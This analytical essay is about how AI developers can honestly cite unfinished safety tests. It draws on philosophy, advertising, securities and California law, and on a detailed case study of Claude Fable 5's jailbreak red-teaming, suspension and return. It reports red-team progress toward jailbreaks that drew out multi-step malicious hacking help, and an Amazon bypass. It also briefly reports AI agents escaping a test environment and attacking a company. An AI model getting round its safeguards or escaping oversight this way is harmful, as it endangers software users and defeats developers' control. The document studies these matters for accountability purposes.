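An argument from ignorance concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that this can be reasonable, though textbooks often treat it as a fallacy. The argument needs the extra premise that if the claim were true, the investigation would have shown it. Someone who looks in a small fridge and sees no milk can conclude that there is none, but a glance into a warehouse wouldn't justify the same conclusion. Even when the premise holds, the conclusion is provisional, and the person should drop it if new evidence turns up.

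Walton would judge such an argument by how far the investigation has got, who has the burden of proof and how strong the proof must be. Changing who has the burden can reverse the conclusion. For example, people who handle guns treat a gun as loaded until someone has checked it, so they don't assume it's unloaded just because nobody has shown that it's loaded.

Whether Walton's extra premise is true for Alder depends on which danger the company wants to exclude. Suppose its safeguards were weak enough for testers to find a universal jailbreak every 100 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 400 hours would be about 2%, so the company can reasonably conclude that the safeguards are not that weak. If a jailbreak took 2,000 hours to find on average, that chance would be 82%, so the company couldn't argue that its testers would have found one.

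Finishing the test would not help much with that harder case, because the chance of finding nothing in the full 1,000 hours would still be 61%. An unfinished test can therefore support a modest claim even when the finished test would be too weak to support a more ambitious one.

### Five sentences about Alder

The table applies these ideas to five sentences the company might publish. "Failure" means a universal jailbreak, and "it" in the fifth sentence means the possibility that one exists.

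| Sentence | Literal meaning | What readers are likely to conclude | Evidence needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is safe." | Alder will not cause serious harm. | The company has tested for every serious danger and knows the answer. | A complete safety case that covers all the main routes to harm |
| "We found no failures." | The company's testers found no universal jailbreak. | The test is finished, it would have found a jailbreak, and nobody came close. | A finished test by people who have broken similar models, with no serious near misses |
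| "No tester has yet found a failure." | Nobody who has tested Alder, inside or outside the company, has found one so far. | Many skilled people have tried for a long time. | Results from every tester, and a long and varied set of attacks |
| "Testing continues." | Someone is still testing Alder. | The results so far are good, and the company will act on any bad ones. | Good results so far, staff and time for the remaining tests, and a plan for a bad result |
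| "We cannot rule it out." | The evidence does not exclude a universal jailbreak to the required standard. | The company tried to exclude one and has some specific reason for concern. | Serious tests whose results fall short of a stated standard |

On launch day, "We found no failures" would be true but misleading, because 600 hours of testing remain. "We have found no failures yet" would be more honest. "No tester has found a failure yet" is a broader claim because it also covers outside testers. The company may not know what they have found, or may have heard only from those who wanted to share their results.

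"Testing continues" is the least informative of the five. It would be true even if testers had already found several universal jailbreaks. Readers find it reassuring mainly because they assume the company would have mentioned bad news.

The statement "We cannot rule it out" can mislead in two ways. It may alarm people who don't realise that no test can rule out every jailbreak. It may also make a developer look careful when it has hardly tested anything, since a developer that never ran a test could truthfully say the same. The statement becomes useful when the developer adds what standard it was trying to meet and how far short the evidence fell.

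### Can a developer cite an unfinished test honestly?

Someone might argue that citing an unfinished test is always misleading, and that an honest developer must wait until the test is finished. On this view, a company has no reason to mention a test in a launch announcement unless it supports the launch, so readers will take it as support even though the test has not yet settled the question it was meant to settle.

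That argument is plausible for a bare statement such as "Alder has withstood 400 hours of expert attack." It is much weaker against a notice like this:

> Twenty testers have spent 400 of a planned 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards on the public version of Alder, using only English text. None found a universal jailbreak, but two got past one of Alder's two filters. The safeguards do not fail easily, but we do not yet know whether they would stop a skilled attacker with more time. We will publish the full result, good or bad, by 30 June.

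If these statements are accurate, the company knows each of them. The notice corrects the assumptions that the test is finished and that nobody came close. Readers may still conclude that the safeguards are not very weak, which the evidence supports. They can also work out that testers spent an average of only 20 hours each on the model. So citing an unfinished test is not always misleading.

Samadi thinks readers need to know what the testers tested, what they compared it with, which threshold applied, which safeguards were switched on, how the attackers worked and what remains uncertain. This notice gives no comparison or threshold. The company could improve it by adding how long similar testers took to break its previous model and what result would have made it postpone the launch.

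Better wording can't fix a biased choice of what to publish. Suppose the company ran five independent tests and would announce only a pass. If a dangerous model had a 40% chance of passing each test, it would have a 92% chance of passing at least one. Even an exact description of the announced test would mislead readers unless the company also disclosed the other four.

### The substantiation rule in advertising

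American advertising law treats claims similarly. Under the substantiation doctrine, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about a product before they publish it. The FTC (1984) explains that an objective claim implies to consumers that the advertiser has such a basis, so making the claim without one is deceptive.

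The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) cites a 1977 ruling in which the FTC called it well established that a product claim is not "mere surmise or wishful thinking". This resembles Moore's point that people who state something as fact present themselves as knowing it, but the FTC requires only a reasonable basis.

If an advertisement refers to evidence, as in "tests prove" or "studies show", the company must have at least the level of support it advertises. If the advertisement implies more than it states, the company needs the amount and type of evidence that the advertisement communicates. Preston's *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions* treats misrepresentations of "cited proof" and of "cited evidence" separately. The distinction is useful for Alder because "tests prove that Alder's safeguards work" requires much stronger results than "early tests suggest that Alder's safeguards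 are not easy to break".

When an advertisement doesn't suggest any particular level of support, the FTC considers six factors:

- what kind of claim it is
- what kind of product it concerns
- how much harm it would do if it were false
- how much people would gain from it if it were true
- how expensive the evidence would be to gather
- how much evidence specialists in the field would expect

These are close to the considerations in the rule for releasing a model, which depended on both the harm of a mistake and the cost of another test. A false claim that a model can't help make a nerve agent could have terrible consequences, so the FTC would have good reason to require a lot of evidence. FTC guidance reprinted in FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* says safety claims usually need "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

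The company is also responsible for implied claims, but only for reasonable interpretations of what it published. Alder's developer shouldn't be liable if somebody reads "400 of a planned 1,000 hours" as proof of perfect safety, but it should expect people to read "withstood expert attack" as a claim that the safeguards work. The FTC business guidance *Last Shill and "Test"-ament* also warns companies to understand what a test proves before they cite it, and not to cherry-pick data.

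The timing rule matters most for unfinished tests. Suppose Alder's developer announces at hour 400 that tests prove its safeguards work, then completes the other 600 hours without a jailbreak. It has still broken the rule because it lacked the evidence when it made the claim. The FTC may consider the later results when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the original evidence was, and what order to impose, but it will not let a company replace inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence.

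The doctrine covers only objective claims about a product, so a company might argue that "safe" on its own is too vague to count. It's unclear whether a technical system card is advertising, although a launch announcement that quotes the card is much easier to classify that way.

### Half-truths in securities law

Investors have a different protection in Rule 10b-5(b), which applies to buying and selling securities such as shares. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of a material fact if this makes the company's other statements misleading. A statement made misleading in this way is a half-truth, which courts describe as stating "the truth only so far as it goes" while leaving out critical qualifications.

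The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the limit of the rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, effective in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the new limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because of the declining market for this oil, and its share price fell 41%.

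An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the likely effect of the new limit and that its silence therefore broke Rule 10b-5(b). The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a "pure omission", where a company says nothing, doesn't break this rule even if the company had a duty to speak. The investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

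Moab warned that this would give companies broad immunity when they fraudulently omitted required information. The Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce its own disclosure rules. A separate law covers required facts that a company omits from a registration statement, the document it files before selling securities to the public.

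If Alder's developer sold shares without mentioning its safety tests, an investor could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b) for that silence alone. If the developer told investors that testers had found no universal jailbreak in 400 hours, but left out that two of them had got past a filter, the statement could be a half-truth. The investor would have to show that the missing fact was material. The Court also stressed that the underlying law is aimed at fraud, so the developer may not be liable for an honest but clumsy summary.

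### California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) forbids a frontier AI developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

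The law narrowly defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law could therefore cover a false claim that Alder can't help anyone make a nerve agent, but it would not cover a false claim that Alder gives sound tax advice.

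The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold. Suppose staff tell Alder's chief executive that 600 hours of tests remain, and she then sincerely tells reporters that the safeguards can't fail. The exemption would not apply, because her claim was unreasonable. If she instead repeats a careful report from the testers that turns out to contain a mistake, the exemption would probably protect her company. The exemption is close to Lackey's rule with an added requirement of honesty.

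The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The ban on misleading statements covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

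Outsiders often cannot tell when a statement is misleading, because the test results are private. Employees sometimes can, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that staff can now report to the authorities materially misleading statements about a large developer's safety framework.

The next table compares how the three legal rules treat the cases that divide philosophers.

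| Rule | True claim made without evidence | False claim made on good evidence | No claim at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation | A violation if the claim is objective | Not a violation of this rule, though the FTC can allege falsity separately | Not a violation |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | A violation only if hiding the lack of evidence misleads investors | Untrue, but the law is aimed at fraud | Not a violation |
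| SB 53's rule on statements | Possibly a violation if readers would assume that evidence exists | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | Not a violation |

The FTC rule is the only one that clearly prohibits making a claim without evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true. That makes it the best suited to unfinished tests, where a company may announce a result before it has the evidence.

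### Accusations so far

None of these rules appears to have produced a ruling on a frontier developer's claim about catastrophic risk, but there have been accusations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

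The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. If a framework is ambiguous, a developer can more easily argue that its claim to have followed the framework was reasonable, so the law gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint's front page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

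The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it has published since the attack. The case is about how OpenAI ran its tests, not what they found, but a ruling could still affect statements such as "testing continues", which also reassure people by describing a process.

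A Florida lawsuit deals more directly with the claim that "the model is safe". According to PPC Land (2026), the state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 for deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of "falsely assuring users it was safe". The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT users, such as self-harm, so it may have little relevance to evidence on weapons or large cyberattacks.

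### Would strict rules reward silence?

One objection to these rules is that they give companies a reason to say less. The notice about Alder makes about ten claims, any of which could turn out to be wrong. A company could reduce that risk by saying only "Testing continues", or avoid it by saying nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore delete the most useful part of the notice, the admission that two testers got past a filter. *Macquarie* makes this worry more serious, because under Rule 10b-5(b) a half-truth can lead to liability but a pure omission can't.

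Even under Williamson's strict rule, which limits how strong a claim a speaker may make, a company that can't say "Alder is safe" can still report what its testers did and found. SB 53's good-faith exemption also covers reasonable mistakes in such a report.

Governments can also require companies to disclose information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so they can't avoid the risk of a misleading summary by publishing none. The objection therefore has little force for documents the law requires.

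Assertion norms do not forbid early warnings either. Kvanvig observes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides in the philosophical debate accept that other considerations, such as a risk to someone's life, can override these norms. If Alder's testers suspect a dangerous jailbreak, they should warn people before they are sure. They can usually avoid breaking any norm by saying that they suspect it.

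The objection is strongest for voluntary statements, such as interviews, blog posts and researchers' public comments, because the law doesn't require them and a legal department can easily discourage them. California's lower penalty and good-faith exemption reduce the risk of speaking candidly. But the lower penalty also does less to deter misleading statements, and nobody has shown that $1 million strikes the right balance.

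Customers and journalists can discourage developers from staying silent by asking about particular tests. A developer that won't report a result can still explain why, as Apollo Research reportedly did when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its explanation gave readers more information than "testing continues" would have.

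## The release, suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put the model under export controls, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Both sides acted on incomplete tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still attacking the model's safeguards when Anthropic launched it, and the US government imposed the controls largely because of a report from Amazon about one way to bypass those safeguards.

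Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model but different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. When Fable 5's automated filters, called classifiers, detect a request about cybersecurity or certain other subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded 88.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Because the underlying model could do harm, Anthropic had to argue that Fable 5's users couldn't get access to that ability.

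### The launch claims

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Its evidence included an external bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red-teaming organisations had also found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", meaning tasks with many steps, like a real cyberattack. The announcement added that AISI "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

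That sentence indicated that AISI's test was unfinished and its early results were not entirely good. The system card, published the same day, gave AISI's own account. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not yet reliably get it to complete a long one, but were changing their attack in a way that might succeed. AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing window. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on X that day of "substantial progress", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

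The card also shows that most of the 1,000 hours were spent on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The bounty had a public and a private competition, and the public one used Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards. By 5 June its participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". The number in the announcement therefore appears to be an estimate, equivalent to 36 seconds per attempt, of the effort spent attacking a different model.

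| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, partly extended to longer tasks |
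| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | At least ten days | A Firefox attack and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

The private competition did use Fable 5, but it was too small to add much evidence. If Fable 5 were as hard to break as the model in the public competition, 2,000 submissions would have had a 96% chance of producing no jailbreak. If it were ten times easier to break, the chance would still have been 67%.

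Anthropic acknowledged several of these weaknesses in the card. The safeguards on the two models were similar but not identical. Participants could not run highly automated attacks or go back a step after the classifiers blocked them. An attacker with ordinary programming access to the model could do both.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back, provided better evidence. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that earlier models could usually complete, so failures were probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The results are good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones, but they may exaggerate the difference because Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks that its own automated red-teamers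 generated.

### The standard Anthropic set itself

Anthropic wrote in the card that it expected the safeguards to hold "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but did not claim that they were unbreakable. Holding for several days under such an attack is a usable standard of proof because a test can show whether the safeguards meet it.

The evidence at launch was consistent with this standard being met but did not establish that it was. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier attack before it could exploit one Firefox flaw. The company spent roughly five more days trying to find a universal jailbreak with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique, and failed. AISI had made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak in two or three days and was still improving its attack. With a few more days, it might have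 produced one or found that its method could not be extended to long tasks.

Holding out for several days is also a modest aim when criminals can spend months on an attack. Anthropic answered that safeguards only have to make a jailbreak slow and costly enough for the company to notice and stop it before anyone uses it at scale. It began keeping customer data for 30 days for this purpose. The argument therefore depended on monitoring, which is a sensible second line of defence, but the red-teaming measured how well the classifiers blocked attacks, not how quickly staff would notice a successful one.

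Anthropic launched Fable 5 before AISI had finished its test. Society would probably have lost little if the company had waited a week or two, and the test could clearly have changed the decision. However, Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so the company can repair or withdraw it. That makes an early launch easier to defend, provided that the company has decided in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the model. Anthropic promised to update its defences quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak, but it did not specify any AISI result that would lead it to take Fable 5 down.

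### How the caveat disappeared

Much of the press coverage emphasized the 1,000 hours more than AISI's progress. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* and SecurityWeek both reported the clean bug bounty result without the caveat that accompanied it. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* listed "over 1,000 hours" of external red-teaming and a bug bounty separately, although they were the same body of evidence.

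ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that outside red-teamers "also failed to find universal jailbreaks". The quotation does not include "so far", restrict the claim to long tasks or mention AISI. Unless ITPro shortened the quotation, Anthropic had dropped its own caveat by the time it spoke to the press.

Three days later, Anthropic left the caveat out of its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that its own staff and outside testers, including the US government, AISI and private organisations, had attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". It then wrote, "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak." Readers could easily take this to mean that nobody had come close.

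Whether the sentence was literally true depends on the definition of "universal." In a footnote to the launch announcement, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with a model as if its safeguards were not present. AISI's attack did not meet that definition because it was unreliable on long tasks. In the June 12 statement, Anthropic instead described a method that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. AISI's jailbreak for single questions comes closer to this looser definition because it worked in more than one area of hacking. The sentence was probably still true, but it was closer to being false than a reader would think.

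Anthropic also claimed that these tests showed its safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. AISI had warned that the time and effort its attack took did not measure relative robustness, and that its results were not directly comparable with those from its tests of other safeguards. Support for Anthropic's claim came from other tests, mainly those by its automated attacker and an unnamed partner. The partner had found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful questions, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI got answers to such questions within a few hours using its own jailbreak, which suggests that a clean result can depend heavily on who does the testing.

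Anthropic also wrote in the statement that it had not received a disclosure of a concerning narrower jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". This claim is harder to defend, because Anthropic had reported in its own system card that AISI sometimes obtained several steps of malicious activity. Anthropic may have meant only reports since the launch, or only real damage, but it did not say so.

Quartz (2026) then reported that the American government, AISI and others had tested the models for thousands of hours and that none had found a universal jailbreak. A reader of that report would have counted AISI's unfinished test as evidence for the safeguards, although AISI had found a partial way through them. SiliconANGLE kept the caveat by quoting Davies's post at some length.

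### The export-control order

The government's case began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak that they said gave access to information usable in a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models.

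At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The content of those calls is not public. It is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

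On Friday at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

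Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the government had provided "only" verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. But in the same statement, the company wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order.

For a time, outsiders could not tell which jailbreak had caused the order. SiliconANGLE wrote that people believed it was AISI's, but also cited a Wall Street Journal article saying it was Amazon's. On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had followed Amazon's report, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

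The report may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had widened access to an earlier Mythos model beyond the 111 organisations the administration had approved, and officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the Amazon jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this, and Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak with the company.

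### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on 13 June. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the government then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). This was a second-hand account, which Sacks presented as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. However, Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico much the same and called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

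A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The two sides disagree about how much warning there was, but they largely agree that officials wanted the model taken down and that Amodei argued the bypass was too narrow to justify that.

It is less fair to say that Anthropic "refused to fix" the problem than that it "refused to withdraw" the model. Anthropic eventually trained a classifier to block the technique, but this took roughly two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, and could not have been done in 90 minutes or one morning. The company could have suspended the model, however, as it did that evening. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order, and that Anthropic had been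 "overly confident". If the source is right, a voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed the company much less than the suspension did.

### What the government's evidence supported

The case for the order is that Amazon's technique got past Fable 5's safeguards and that this gave users dangerous abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. The first claim is well supported, and Anthropic itself later described the technique as a bypass.

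The second step needed a comparison with weaker models, because a jailbreak adds little danger if people can already get the same output elsewhere. Officials sent Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to a Politico report republished as *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The NSA may have made the comparison, but the government does not appear to have published it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who heads the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic chose to share it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, which she regarded as the help that defenders need from AI.

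Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. That is true, but whether this bypass did so needed proof.

A better argument for the government is that a small breach is a sign of larger ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how often well-protected models have small breaches too. Suppose testers could find a narrow jailbreak in every badly protected model and in 95% of well-protected ones. Finding one would then multiply the odds that the model was badly protected by only 1.05. The true rates are unknown, but security experts told Fortune that all current models are open to some form of jailbreaking, so the real multiplier is probably also close to 1.

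AISI's interim results would have been a stronger basis for precaution. They came from an experienced government team, involved several steps of a malicious task, and were public from launch day. No published account shows that American officials relied on them.

The order also fitted the evidence poorly. Mythos 5 already had its cyber safeguards switched off for approved defenders, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to restrict Mythos 5. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, but the order dealt only with foreigners. Both features of the order make more sense as a response to the dispute over who had access to Mythos.

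The standard of proof is unclear. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer could meet that standard, and Anthropic replied that applying it across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. But the administration did not apply it that widely. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were below the level of Mythos. Demanding stronger evidence for a more dangerous model is consistent, because the possible harm is greater.

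The administration also had a reasonable case for acting quickly. A mistaken suspension would deprive users of a service for a while, but failing to act on a real threat might let attackers damage banks or power grids. A suspension of a few days can be justified on thin evidence while experts check it. This one lasted 18 days, and its justification should have become stronger over that time. In an open letter that Bracy quotes, nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

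### The evidence for lifting the controls

The comparison with weaker models was the most important evidence to emerge in those weeks. Anthropic reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, also reproduced the single exploit demonstration.

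If these results are accurate, nothing in Amazon's report required a Mythos-class model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not publish the number of attempts or how much guidance each model received. It also concluded more broadly that the technique had not exposed any unique Mythos-level abilities. This is true of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but their results, like a successful capability test, set only a lower bound on what is possible. Finding out whether the technique could have produced something worse would require trying it on problems that weaker models cannot solve, and Anthropic did not report such a test.

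The company's new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". At a block rate of exactly 99%, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic had already argued that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the user. The figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new technique. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests.

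The third piece of evidence was the view of the government's testing centre, CAISI. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Its conclusions are known only from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment, so outsiders cannot check what it tested or whether it attached conditions to its praise.

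If Anthropic reported the centre's view accurately, the government suspended the model over safeguards, in place on 12 June, that its own specialists tested and considered extraordinarily strong. The suspension and the specialists' view are compatible only if "extraordinarily strong" safeguards can still be too weak for a Mythos-class model. In that case, the praise is also too vague to justify the model's return.

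Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It announced these commitments together with the lifting of the controls, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government's decision depended on the evidence rather than the promises.

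### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about how severe a jailbreak has to be before someone must act. Anthropic has begun to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

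An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points and adds the scores:

- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

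Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also score CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Officials who thought it exposed Mythos-level abilities would have scored it higher. The scale would have focused both sides on whether other available models can do the same thing, which they could test, but it would not have ended the disagreement.

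The draft does not specify what capability gain to assume before anyone has run that comparison, which was the question that mattered on 12 June. A cautious rule would treat the gain as high until tests showed otherwise, and a permissive one would treat it as zero. The draft also doesn't connect the levels to decisions such as withdrawing a model. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on countermeasures for the most severe class, but governments would still have to decide for themselves when to intervene.

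When danger is measured against existing tools, the baseline rises as companies release more capable models, so the same jailbreak gets a lower score even if it could do just as much damage. This is reasonable for judging one company's contribution to the risk, but less reassuring as a measure of total risk, because every company could have a low score while attackers' abilities kept growing.

### Universal jailbreaks since the launch

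Within days of the launch, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed the claim. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes such disputes to different definitions of "jailbreak". Companies tend to mean a complete and reliable bypass of all the filters, while researchers mean any method that produces forbidden output, even occasionally. This explanation only partly fits Anthropic, because the company also calls narrow bypasses jailbreaks and applies the stricter definition only to universal ones.

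On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 "at the time of writing" and that expert researchers were still looking. In September, it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the model's successor, Fable 5.1. These claims differ because, on the draft scale, a jailbreak could work for many kinds of attack and still be rated below critical.

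In its launch-day statement on Fable 5, AISI left open whether the attack it was modifying would work on long tasks. It does not appear to have published a later result for the model.

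## What regulators require and how they decide on incomplete tests

British law did not require Anthropic to wait for AISI's results before releasing Fable 5. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess the most serious risks of their models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. But the developer still decides whether its evidence is good enough for a release, and doesn't need a regulator's approval.

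### The European Union's duties for developers

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", broadly the risk that a highly capable model causes large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider, usually the developer, to evaluate such a model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

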